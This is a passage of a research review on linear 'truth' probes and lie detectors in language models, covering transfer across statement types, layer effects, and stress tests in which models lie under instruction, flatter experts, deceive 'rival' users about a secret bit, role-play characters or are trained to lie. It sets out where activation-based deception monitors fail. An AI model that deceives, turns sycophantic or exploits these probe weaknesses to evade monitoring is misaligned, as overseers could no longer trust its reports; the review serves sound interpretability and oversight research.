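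Layer normalisation, a standard step that here divides the activation by its length, solves the problem. Every activation at the attribute's position also contains a fixed marker of size 1 for that position. If all the contributions have strength 1 before averaging, the activation has length √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false one. Normalisation then shrinks the marker to 0.71 or 0.58 respectively, so a probe that reads only the marker can separate the two cases. Normalisation also adjusts the model's confidence at x′. The activation there is shorter after a true pair, so dividing by its length leaves a larger score for the correct y′. After a false pair, the scores are smaller, and the correct y′ ties with the attribute that the first subject should have had.

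Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, and found that it learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the pairs and predicted the correct y′ almost with certainty, even after a false first pair. Truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500 batches. This change was quite abrupt, and the model's confidence after false pairs fell at roughly the same time. A higher ρ delayed the second phase. With no false examples, the second phase never occurred, apparently because attention learns to ignore the first pair when checking it brings no benefit.

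Small transformers with MLP blocks went through the same phases when the researchers trained them on English sentences about one relation at a time, such as where people work. Large models match the theory only in part. In Llama 3 8B, putting two false sentences before a statement instead of true ones made the correct ending about 4.5 times less probable. For Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, the researchers tracked how many facts it could complete and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true:

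| Training step | Facts completed | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The probe improved while the model was still memorising, with no sudden second phase. The researchers also did not find that layer normalisation made truth decodable in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as only one possible route.

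The toy dataset also leaves out most of what connects real statements. It has a single relation, its falsehoods are random, and no fact follows from others, as "Paris is in Europe" follows from "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe". More importantly for interpreting probes, "true" here means only the attribute that most often follows a subject in training, so a misconception that appears more often than its correction would count as true. The model also benefits from representing whether the whole passage is reliable, which depends on the text around a statement as much as on the statement itself.

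## How far a truth probe carries over to new statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not outside it. If so, the classifier would be of little use, because the statements people want to check rarely resemble its training data.

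### Two truth vectors

*Truth is Universal* explains the failure with two vectors. It models the activation at the end of a statement as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general vector t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive vector t_P does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones. Neither is a unit vector, because its length measures how strongly it separates true statements from false ones.

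A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements finds a direction proportional to t_G + t_P. The table shows how it would score four statements if the two vectors were perpendicular and had lengths of 1 and 2:

| Statement | Activation minus μ | Score if t_P is longer | Score if t_G is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | t_G + t_P | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −t_G − t_P | −5 | −5 |
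| Paris is not in Japan (true) | t_G − t_P | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −t_G + t_P | 3 | −3 |

The score of a true negated statement is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so the probe works on negated statements only if t_G is longer. If the lengths are equal, it can't separate them at all, and if t_P is longer, it gets them backwards. The association between "Paris" and "France" that Marks and Tegmark proposed as a second feature would behave just like t_P.

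The researchers fitted both vectors by least squares at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics. On topics left out of the fit, t_G separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC close to 1, whether the statements were affirmative or negated. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Five other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Adding German statements, or statements containing "and" or "or", revealed no third vector of comparable importance.

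After the researchers projected out both vectors, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics.

### A balance that shifts with depth

*Truth is Universal* used layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each class. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted probes at all 32 layers of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on other such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and began to work only in the middle layers.

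The researchers also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two vectors explains:

| Layer | General vector | Polarity-sensitive vector | Prediction for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | no separation |
| 16 | the larger share | declining | correct |

The last column applies the formula above, assuming that these shares are proportional to the squared lengths. Its values match the probes' results in the early and middle layers.

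Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. The equation can still describe other layers if the lengths change, but truth occupies two dimensions of similar importance only at layer 12. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 would have found mostly t_P and might have concluded that the model has no general truth direction, while one who looked only at a late layer might have missed t_P. This change across layers fits the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama 2 13B.

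The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probe for an inconsistency in the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

| Model | Successful topics, out of six |
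|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

Instruction tuning did not change the count in the three smaller models. In the more capable models, simple linear probes did about as well as Azaria and Mitchell's network, which supports the view that the model matters more than the probe.

But an AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success here. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two vectors equally strong, so a slightly later layer might have given a better result. Some of the apparent trend could therefore reflect how far past the transition each chosen layer was. Bao and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models larger than 70 billion parameters, and they leave open whether more advanced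 models represent truth consistently.

### Statements that have to be worked out

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take more than one step to verify. One set had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Others contained arithmetic with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". The false answers were off by at most 10.

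Probes could not decode the truth of these statements until later layers than for plain facts, and they decoded it less well. For sums with one operation, the AUROC was still only about 0.65 at layer 12. Counting statements were easy with two cities, probably because "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" only requires both cities to be in France. The AUROC dropped with three cities and fell very little more with four or five.

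Transfer at layer 25 was uneven:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, five cities | Counting, five cities | 0.82 |
| Counting, two cities | Counting, five cities | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic, one operation | Plain, negated and joined city facts | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic, two operations | Arithmetic, three operations | below 0.65 |

A probe trained on one-step sums did better on statements about cities than a probe trained on two-step sums did on three-step sums. This is hard to explain if arithmetic and geography each have their own truth direction. A simpler explanation is that the model often hasn't computed whether a three-step sum is correct by the time it reaches the full stop, in which case no probe could find the answer at that point. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models can judge these statements correctly when asked, so we can't confirm this from their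 data. This explanation also wouldn't account for the counting result, where a probe trained on longer lists found a signal that a probe trained on pairs missed. The harder statements are also longer, which could affect the results.

### Asking for a verdict

All these probes used bare statements. Poulis and colleagues then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes on the last token. For plain, negated and joined facts, the new probes' directions were almost perpendicular to those of the old probes. When applied to the new prompts, the old probes lost a lot of accuracy at some layers for plain and negated facts, and at most layers for counting. They lost less accuracy on arithmetic.

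Changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference. But when the researchers removed "Answer" and kept the question, the directions were roughly the same as for bare statements, so the question alone doesn't explain the change. Putting an unrelated opening, such as "Green table running bright.", before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, but less, and it didn't improve transfer the way the real question did.

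One explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that a probe at "Answer:" detects the verdict the model is about to give. Marks and Tegmark's patching experiments suggested that the activation at the end of such a prompt encodes the answer. The activation before a "yes" would be similar for a sum and a fact about Paris, so probes that detect the upcoming answer should transfer well. With instructions, the AUROC of one-step arithmetic probes on city facts did rise from 0.96 to 1.0. If this explanation is right, better transfer would show only that the model represents its verdicts similarly across topics, and a truth probe at "Answer:" would be no more informative than the model's answer.

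The details also vary between models. Poulis and colleagues tested two Llama and two Gemma models, each with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the Gemma models, instructions helped mainly when a probe trained on counting was tested on simple facts.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of statements, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They had Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements of each of four types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). For a fifth type, ethical, they took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset. They trained logistic regressions on activations averaged over the model's part of each text, which was the claim itself or, for ethical statements, a verdict on the action.

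Probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the others. For example, a definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. The probes also transferred to some existing tests in which models deceive in pursuit of a goal, but they reached only about 0.55 on two new sets:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model answers a multiple-choice science question, then answers it again after a user who claims expertise has suggested an answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the new answer counts as a lie. If the user had suggested the model's original answer and the model keeps it, the answer counts as honest.
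- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. True statements count as lies here, because the prompt calls for false ones.

Because the labels in the expectation-inverted set are reversed, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score close to 0 on it, while one that tracked what the prompt calls for would score close to 1. The probes for ordinary truth scored 0.55, so they apparently tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on the inverted set had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary types, so it partly got them backwards, as its reversed labels would suggest.

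On the sycophantic set, the model's belief may sometimes have changed. If someone who claims to be a Stanford physics professor persuades the model, its new answer is no longer a lie, and a perfect probe for belief would rate the "lies" and the honest answers alike. Ying and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by keeping only questions the model had been confident about or, in a second version, had answered correctly. The results were similar, but a model can be confident and still defer to an expert. Llama switched its answer in 8.5% of cases, more often when it had been less confident.

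### A shared direction or a sum of separate ones

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did about as well on each set as the best individual probe. They infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single set doesn't find it. Their "spectrum" hypothesis is that a model has truth directions ranging from ones that work for all kinds of statements to ones that work for only one kind.

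However, a direction that works on every kind of statement may just be the sum of several that each work on only some kinds. Suppose that true and false statements differ only in the first coordinate in a geography set, and only in the second in a sycophancy set. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) each separate true from false in one set and fail on the other. A probe with weights (1, 1) does so perfectly in both, although the sets have no truth direction in common. The model's 8,192 dimensions leave plenty of room for such sums. Ying and colleagues suggest this as a reason why steering along their general direction didn't make the model more accurate.

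A better test is to try a jointly trained probe on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on. Ying and colleagues tested theirs on new examples from the same datasets used in training. Liu and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, came closer to this test. In their study, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks.

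The evidence for set-specific directions is more direct. Ying and colleagues used repeated projection, as in INLP, to remove the directions that worked across all sets, then those shared by several. New probes trained on what remained were still accurate on their own set but mostly close to chance on the others. The leftover direction for cities in *Truth is Universal* was also set-specific.

They also used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time. Probes for the other types still classified their own statements perfectly, but they transferred far worse to some sets while still transferring to others. If all types shared a single truth direction, erasing it for one type would have removed it for all of them.

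### Measuring whether two probes agree

Studies that argue for separate truth directions often point to the small cosines between probes. Ying and colleagues show that this can be misleading, and propose a version weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the test set:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weight vectors of the two probes. When Σ is the identity matrix, the weighted cosine equals the plain cosine. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated. If a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), the plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes disagree only on the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first. Emneby and colleagues' least-squares probes had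 the same problem, with large weights on components that vary little.

Across pairs of training and test sets, the weighted cosine predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine's R² was always at least 0.95, while the plain cosine's fell as low as 0.01.

This near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test set. The probe trained on the test set's own domain classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely follow that probe's must also do well. Calculating the cosine requires the probe from the new domain, and therefore labels from that domain, so the cosine can't be used to predict how a probe will do on an unlabelled kind of lie.

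The plain cosine between most pairs of probes was close to zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly, so a small plain cosine is weak evidence by itself. Poulis and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions with and without instructions, but the loss of accuracy on the new prompts is their more convincing result.

### Base models and chat models

Training a language model to predict text produces a base model, and further training turns it into a chat model. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models using probes trained on their four non-ethical types and tested on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for both the Llama 8B and 70B base models, but 0.59 for the 8B chat model and 0.62 for the 70B one.

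They suggest that later training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't show that one causes the other. In Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, the gap appeared only when the probe was fitted with a much stronger penalty on its weights. Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector.

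### Whether the model's own answer is correct

Related studies label the model's own answers instead of statements, and test whether a probe can detect which answers are right. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that such probes transfer between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between very different ones. They concluded that models have several distinct notions of truth. Azizian and colleagues (2025) reported nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. According to Ying and colleagues, the plain cosines in that study had a correlation of only 0.59 with transfer, and they attribute this low correlation to the cosine measure.

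Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Correctness Is a Direction*, using mean differences. For each of fifty questions, they took the activation at the end of the correct answer and subtracted the average activation at the end of the wrong answers. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then used it to choose answers to new questions. They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The answers came from multiple-choice tests rather than from the models, so the labels are closer to marking whether a statement is true than whether a model's output is correct.

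A direction fitted on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, also helped with history questions in all three small models tested. On TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing the answer with the highest log-probability, whereas a direction fitted on TruthfulQA raised it by 38 to 45 points. On a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a text, the science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. That test doesn't measure truth, so the drop is weak evidence about truth directions. The gap on TruthfulQA is better evidence of limited transfer, although a direction fitted there could also pick up the cautious wording of many correct answers.

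Armstrong and colleagues put more weight on the cosines between directions from different tests, none of which exceeded 0.31. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest was 0.10. Sampling error partly explains why these cosines are low. If each of the 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of about σ between questions, averaging fifty questions leaves noise with a squared length of about 4,096σ²/50 = 82σ². Armstrong and colleagues report that the average was 11.2σ long, so its squared length was 125σ². About two thirds of that is noise, so even two directions fitted to different questions from the same test would have a cosine of only about 0.35. The 0.10 in Llama is lower than this, which still suggests that the tests differ, but not that their directions are independent.

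Results on the models' own answers seem to conflict. Armstrong and colleagues had a model give five answers to each trivia question in the TriviaQA dataset, then used the science direction to pick one. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have scored 46.7%. They attribute the result to the difference in format between short test answers and free text.

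Bao and colleagues had more success with a linear probe trained on simple statements. They sampled twenty answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 3.1 8B, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore rejected only about 7% of the correct answers, but accepted about 65% of the wrong ones.

A difference between the two tasks could explain the conflict. Bao and colleagues filtered answers to many questions at once, so their probe could gain accuracy by detecting which questions the model tends to answer correctly. Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, predicted a model's accuracy from activations on the question alone. Armstrong and colleagues' direction had to choose among five answers to the same question, and knowing that the question is easy doesn't help with that. Testing whether a probe responds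 to the answer would require comparing its scores for right and wrong answers to the same question.

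## Telling truth apart from likelihood, compliance and a role's beliefs

In most datasets, the model usually assigns true answers a higher probability than false ones, and a chat model that gives true answers is usually doing what the prompt asks. A probe could therefore track likelihood or compliance instead of truth and still score well on new topics. Researchers check for this with test data in which true answers lack the rival property and false ones have it. If every true answer in a test is improbable and every false one is probable, a probe for truth will have an AUROC near 1, and a probe for likelihood will have one near 0. Marks and Tegmark's negated city statements partly meet this condition, since the true ones tend to be less likely than the false ones. Recent studies build similar tests for compliance and for the beliefs of a character that the model plays.

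### One set of labels with two meanings

A model can be asked whether a statement is true and instructed either to be honest or to lie. The prescribed answer is the one, "True" or "False", that the instruction calls for.

| Statement | Instruction | Truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | be honest | 1 | 1 |
| false | be honest | 0 | 0 |
| true | lie | 1 | 0 |
| false | lie | 0 | 1 |

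If a researcher trains a probe only on honest runs (the top two rows), the truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are identical, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" have the same weights. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this perfect aliasing.

In the lying runs, the prescribed answer is always the reverse of the truth. Exchanging positive and negative examples turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so on those runs

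AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

If the probe scores 0.1 as a truth probe, it scores 0.9 as a probe for the prescribed answer. So a low score on lies is not evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

Training on all four rows, with truth as the label, removes the ambiguity. Truth depends on how the prescribed answer and the instruction combine, so a linear score that adds a contribution from each can't capture it. For the same reason, such a score couldn't separate true pairs from false ones in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model before normalisation. A linear probe that gets all four rows right must use something in the activation besides the answer and the instruction.

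### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* tests this with a game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model answers with one of two letters, and the prompt changes what the letters mean on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit. Some models learned the game through rewards, and others were just told to deceive rivals.

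The study fitted logistic probes for the true bit at the last token of the prompt, first on ally trials alone and then on trials of both kinds. These are their scores at the final layer on about 150 held-out rival trials:

| Model | Learned from | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (three runs) | rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
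| Llama 3.1 8B | rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe can still recover the bit perfectly from the first five models, although the ally-trained probe alone would suggest that they no longer represent it. In Mistral, by contrast, the ally-trained probe followed the true bit. Mistral never learned the game properly and gave every rival the same answer. So when properties are aliased, we can't tell from the training data which one a probe will follow.

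The comparison has two weaknesses. Training on both roles also doubled the number of examples, from about 350 to 700, and the study included no version with equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit. For example, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This delay suggests that the model computed the bit. But the models in this version lied to rivals only some of the time, and three attempts to teach the game through rewards failed, so the most striking result in the table remains untested for a bit that the model has to infer.

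The study also found that refitting a probe can create a difference that isn't in the model. It gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. When a new probe was trained on ally trials for each wording, AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which could suggest that some wordings made the model stop representing the truth. But a single probe, fitted on one reference wording and used unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen. For one wording, the fixed and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. A fixed probe can also be unreliable, since directions fitted on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when the bit had to be inferred.

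Training on both roles requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which won't be available for a monitor meant to catch the model's first lie.

### Models with an instruction to lie

The same ambiguity affects studies that fit a separate probe for each instruction. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave models factual statements with a prompt that demanded honesty, a neutral prompt, or one that demanded incorrect assessments. On plain affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% to 10% under the deceptive prompt, and that of Gemma 2 9B fell from 98% to 16%. (Not every model obeyed, and Mistral 7B still got 92% right.)

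For Llama and Gemma, the researchers trained probes to predict the "True" or "False" that each prompt called for. The probes worked under all three prompts, best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the factual signal survives the instruction and that later layers change the answer. But the deceptive prompt calls for the opposite of the true answer, so a linear probe for one predicts the other equally well if its sign is reversed. The result is therefore consistent with the model keeping the truth until late layers, but also with it having already replaced the truth with the planned lie. Training a probe under one prompt and testing it under another could distinguish these possibilities.

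Long and colleagues also compared sparse autoencoder features under honest, neutral and deceptive prompts. In Llama, the average features for the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, while those for the honest and neutral prompts stayed similar throughout. Since the deceptive prompt also contains words like "dishonest", some of that gap probably reflects the instruction rather than whether a statement is true.

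### Fifteen characters who deny the facts

A model told to lie gives an answer that differs from its honest one, but a model told to play a flat-earther says false things that are sincere from the character's point of view. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses characters of this kind to test whether probes track the model's default beliefs or the role's.

Its fifteen characters include five who could exist today, such as an astrologer, five from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. A short system prompt identifies the character but gives no instructions on what to answer. The researchers wrote yes/no questions on which the character would contradict the facts. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer each question in a short sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. An automatic judge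 and a human reviewer removed unclear cases, leaving 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses. The researchers count the assistant's answers as honest and the character's as lies.

This version of the test is too easy because the system prompt alone predicts the label, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the word "astrologer". The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the conspiracy theorist calls the 1969 Moon landing fake in one example and real in the other. In this shared-persona design, the true answer is out of character, less probable and contrary to the instruction. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs, likelihood or compliance will therefore tend to rank the false answer higher.

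Three smaller tests try to separate the rivals:

| Rival | Set-up | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Sixteen quiz rounds, in which false answers earn points, precede the question | improbable | probable |
| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but needn't say so | 42, against Nora's belief | 13, as Nora believes |
| Compliance | "What is 7 + 6?", with an order to use square brackets | 13, in parentheses | 11, in square brackets |

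The researchers tested eight linear probes from earlier work, plus a chat version of one of them. The probes differ mainly in their training data. One, from Cooney's *Did you lie?* (2026), reads the activation where the model answers that question about its previous reply. The table uses the study's names for the probes, most of which are named after the researchers who proposed them. The scores are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, and "own prompts" refers to the easy version.

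| Probe | Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | facts as bare text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | the same facts as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou RepE | facts after orders to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
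| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | nearly the same, with a logistic fit | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | characters with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | "Did you lie?" after honest and false replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
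| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Are you being deceptive?", yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The study's new probe | facts, plus true answers that break an order | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe fails at least one of the three tests on the right. All but Self-Description fail the compliance test, where they rate an incorrect sum in the requested brackets above a correct sum in other brackets. Self-Description fails the persona belief test, where its ranking is exactly reversed.

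Did-You-Lie drops from 0.901 to 0.328 under the shared persona, possibly because the model answers the follow-up question in character. If so, a model playing a flat-earther would admit to lying after calling the Earth round. Inserted text isn't the problem in itself, since Did-You-Lie scored 0.991 when the researchers put both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt.

The three tests don't fully explain the shared-persona results. DolusChat has the worst compliance score in the table, yet it holds up at 0.901 under the shared persona, where the true answers are also the disobedient ones. Obeying a rule about brackets and staying in character may look quite different in the activations. The two Gemma models make the mismatch plainer:

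| Probe | Gemma 3, shared persona | Gemma 3, lowest of the three tests | Gemma 4, shared persona | Gemma 4, lowest of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.823 | 0.050 | 0.626 | 0.001 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 0.668 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.044 |
| Zou RepE | 0.201 | 0.000 | 0.547 | 0.026 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.613 | 0.074 | 0.607 | 0.285 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.751 | 0.113 | 0.838 | 0.788 |
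| Did-You-Lie | 0.595 | 0.625 | 0.171 | 0.990 |
| DolusChat | 0.934 | 0.679 | 0.955 | 0.355 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | 0.116 | 0.492 | 0.916 | 0.001 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | 0.500 | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.382 |
| The study's new probe | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie passes all three tests almost perfectly but ranks most of the characters' falsehoods above the truth. The researchers conclude that they haven't found every property a probe might track instead of truth. The claim that every earlier probe fails at least one test fully holds only for Llama, since a few of these probes stay well above chance on all three tests in one Gemma model or the other.

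### What the new probe does differently

The new probe is trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, in affirmative and negated form. The researchers also added questions where the system prompt calls for a false answer. For example, the system prompt might say to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The false but obedient reply gets more than 99% of the probability that the model divides between the two, so the true reply in these examples is both disobedient and unlikely. Training on allies and rivals together uses the same idea.

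The probe also reads a different token, the marker that ends the assistant's turn. In an ablation in Llama, this change produced most of the improvement on the characters. Moving the bare-text probe to that marker raised its shared-persona score from 0.607 to 0.898, and the chat format then made little difference (0.885). Adding the contrary orders raised the shared-persona score to 0.975, even without the chemical elements, and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

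Perfect scores on the three small tests aren't surprising, because the researchers built the training data to separate truth from those rivals. The shared-persona scores are better evidence, since no character appears in the training data. They are lowest for fictional characters. For the Harry Potter wizard, the AUROC is 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that the model's facts about well-described fictional worlds are entangled with its facts about the real one. On the easy version with the original prompts, some earlier probes do better than the new one in the Gemma models. All the characters come from a system prompt and a single question, so the tests don't cover a model that gradually takes on a role over a long conversation.

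They also don't cover models trained to lie. Cooney built 13 such reasoning models, whose written reasoning shows that they believe the opposite of their answers. Across 31 open models, four detectors got better at detecting prompted lies as the models became more capable. Every detector based on activations or probabilities did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie, though Did-You-Lie kept the most signal. A judge that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the experiment included only models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

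### Playing a role and taking on its beliefs

If a probe follows the character's beliefs, the probe may be at fault, or the role may have changed what the model represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for such changes with fifteen historical characters, including Aristotle and Darwin. Its main comparison is between statements now known to be false that the character would have accepted and other falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an ether carries light waves. If only the accepted statements move towards "true", the role must be responsible.

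Probe scores are scaled so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. Prompts, and even further training on 300 in-character answers, barely changed the scores of the accepted falsehoods. Two other kinds of training changed scores more. Open Character Training rewards answers that fit a written description of the character. Emergent misalignment is the broad shift towards harmful views that can follow from training on a narrow set of bad examples, here medical advice. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. For emergent misalignment, it shows the rise in scores for statements that deny atrocities or praise those responsible.

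| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the falsehood when challenged | Reasons from it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The top row looks like acting, because the model speaks as Darwin but usually gives up Darwin's errors when someone objects. The middle row is harder to classify, because the model defends the character's errors as firmly as the misaligned model defends its own, but its probe scores move less than half as far. The models trained on in-character answers more often defend statements with higher probe scores, though the correlation is weak (0.21).

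Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track plausibility. Falsehoods that the character would accept scored 0.43 after training on in-character answers, so before the model played any character they must have scored about 0.38, well above the average falsehood. The team also found that a probe trained on bare text works on chat-formatted statements at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B (AUROC 0.92) but is at chance at layers 24 to 30. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* read its bare-text probe at layer 18, which may partly explain why the probe did so badly there.

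### Drift during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a probe through whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They trained it on yes/no questions, each with both possible answers filled in, and summed up its performance as

margin = Σ [score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer]

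The margin turns negative when the probe classifies the answers backwards. This happened almost immediately when the user declared "opposite day" and the conversation continued with a few reversed answers. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer the situation called for, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by whether each answer was factually true.

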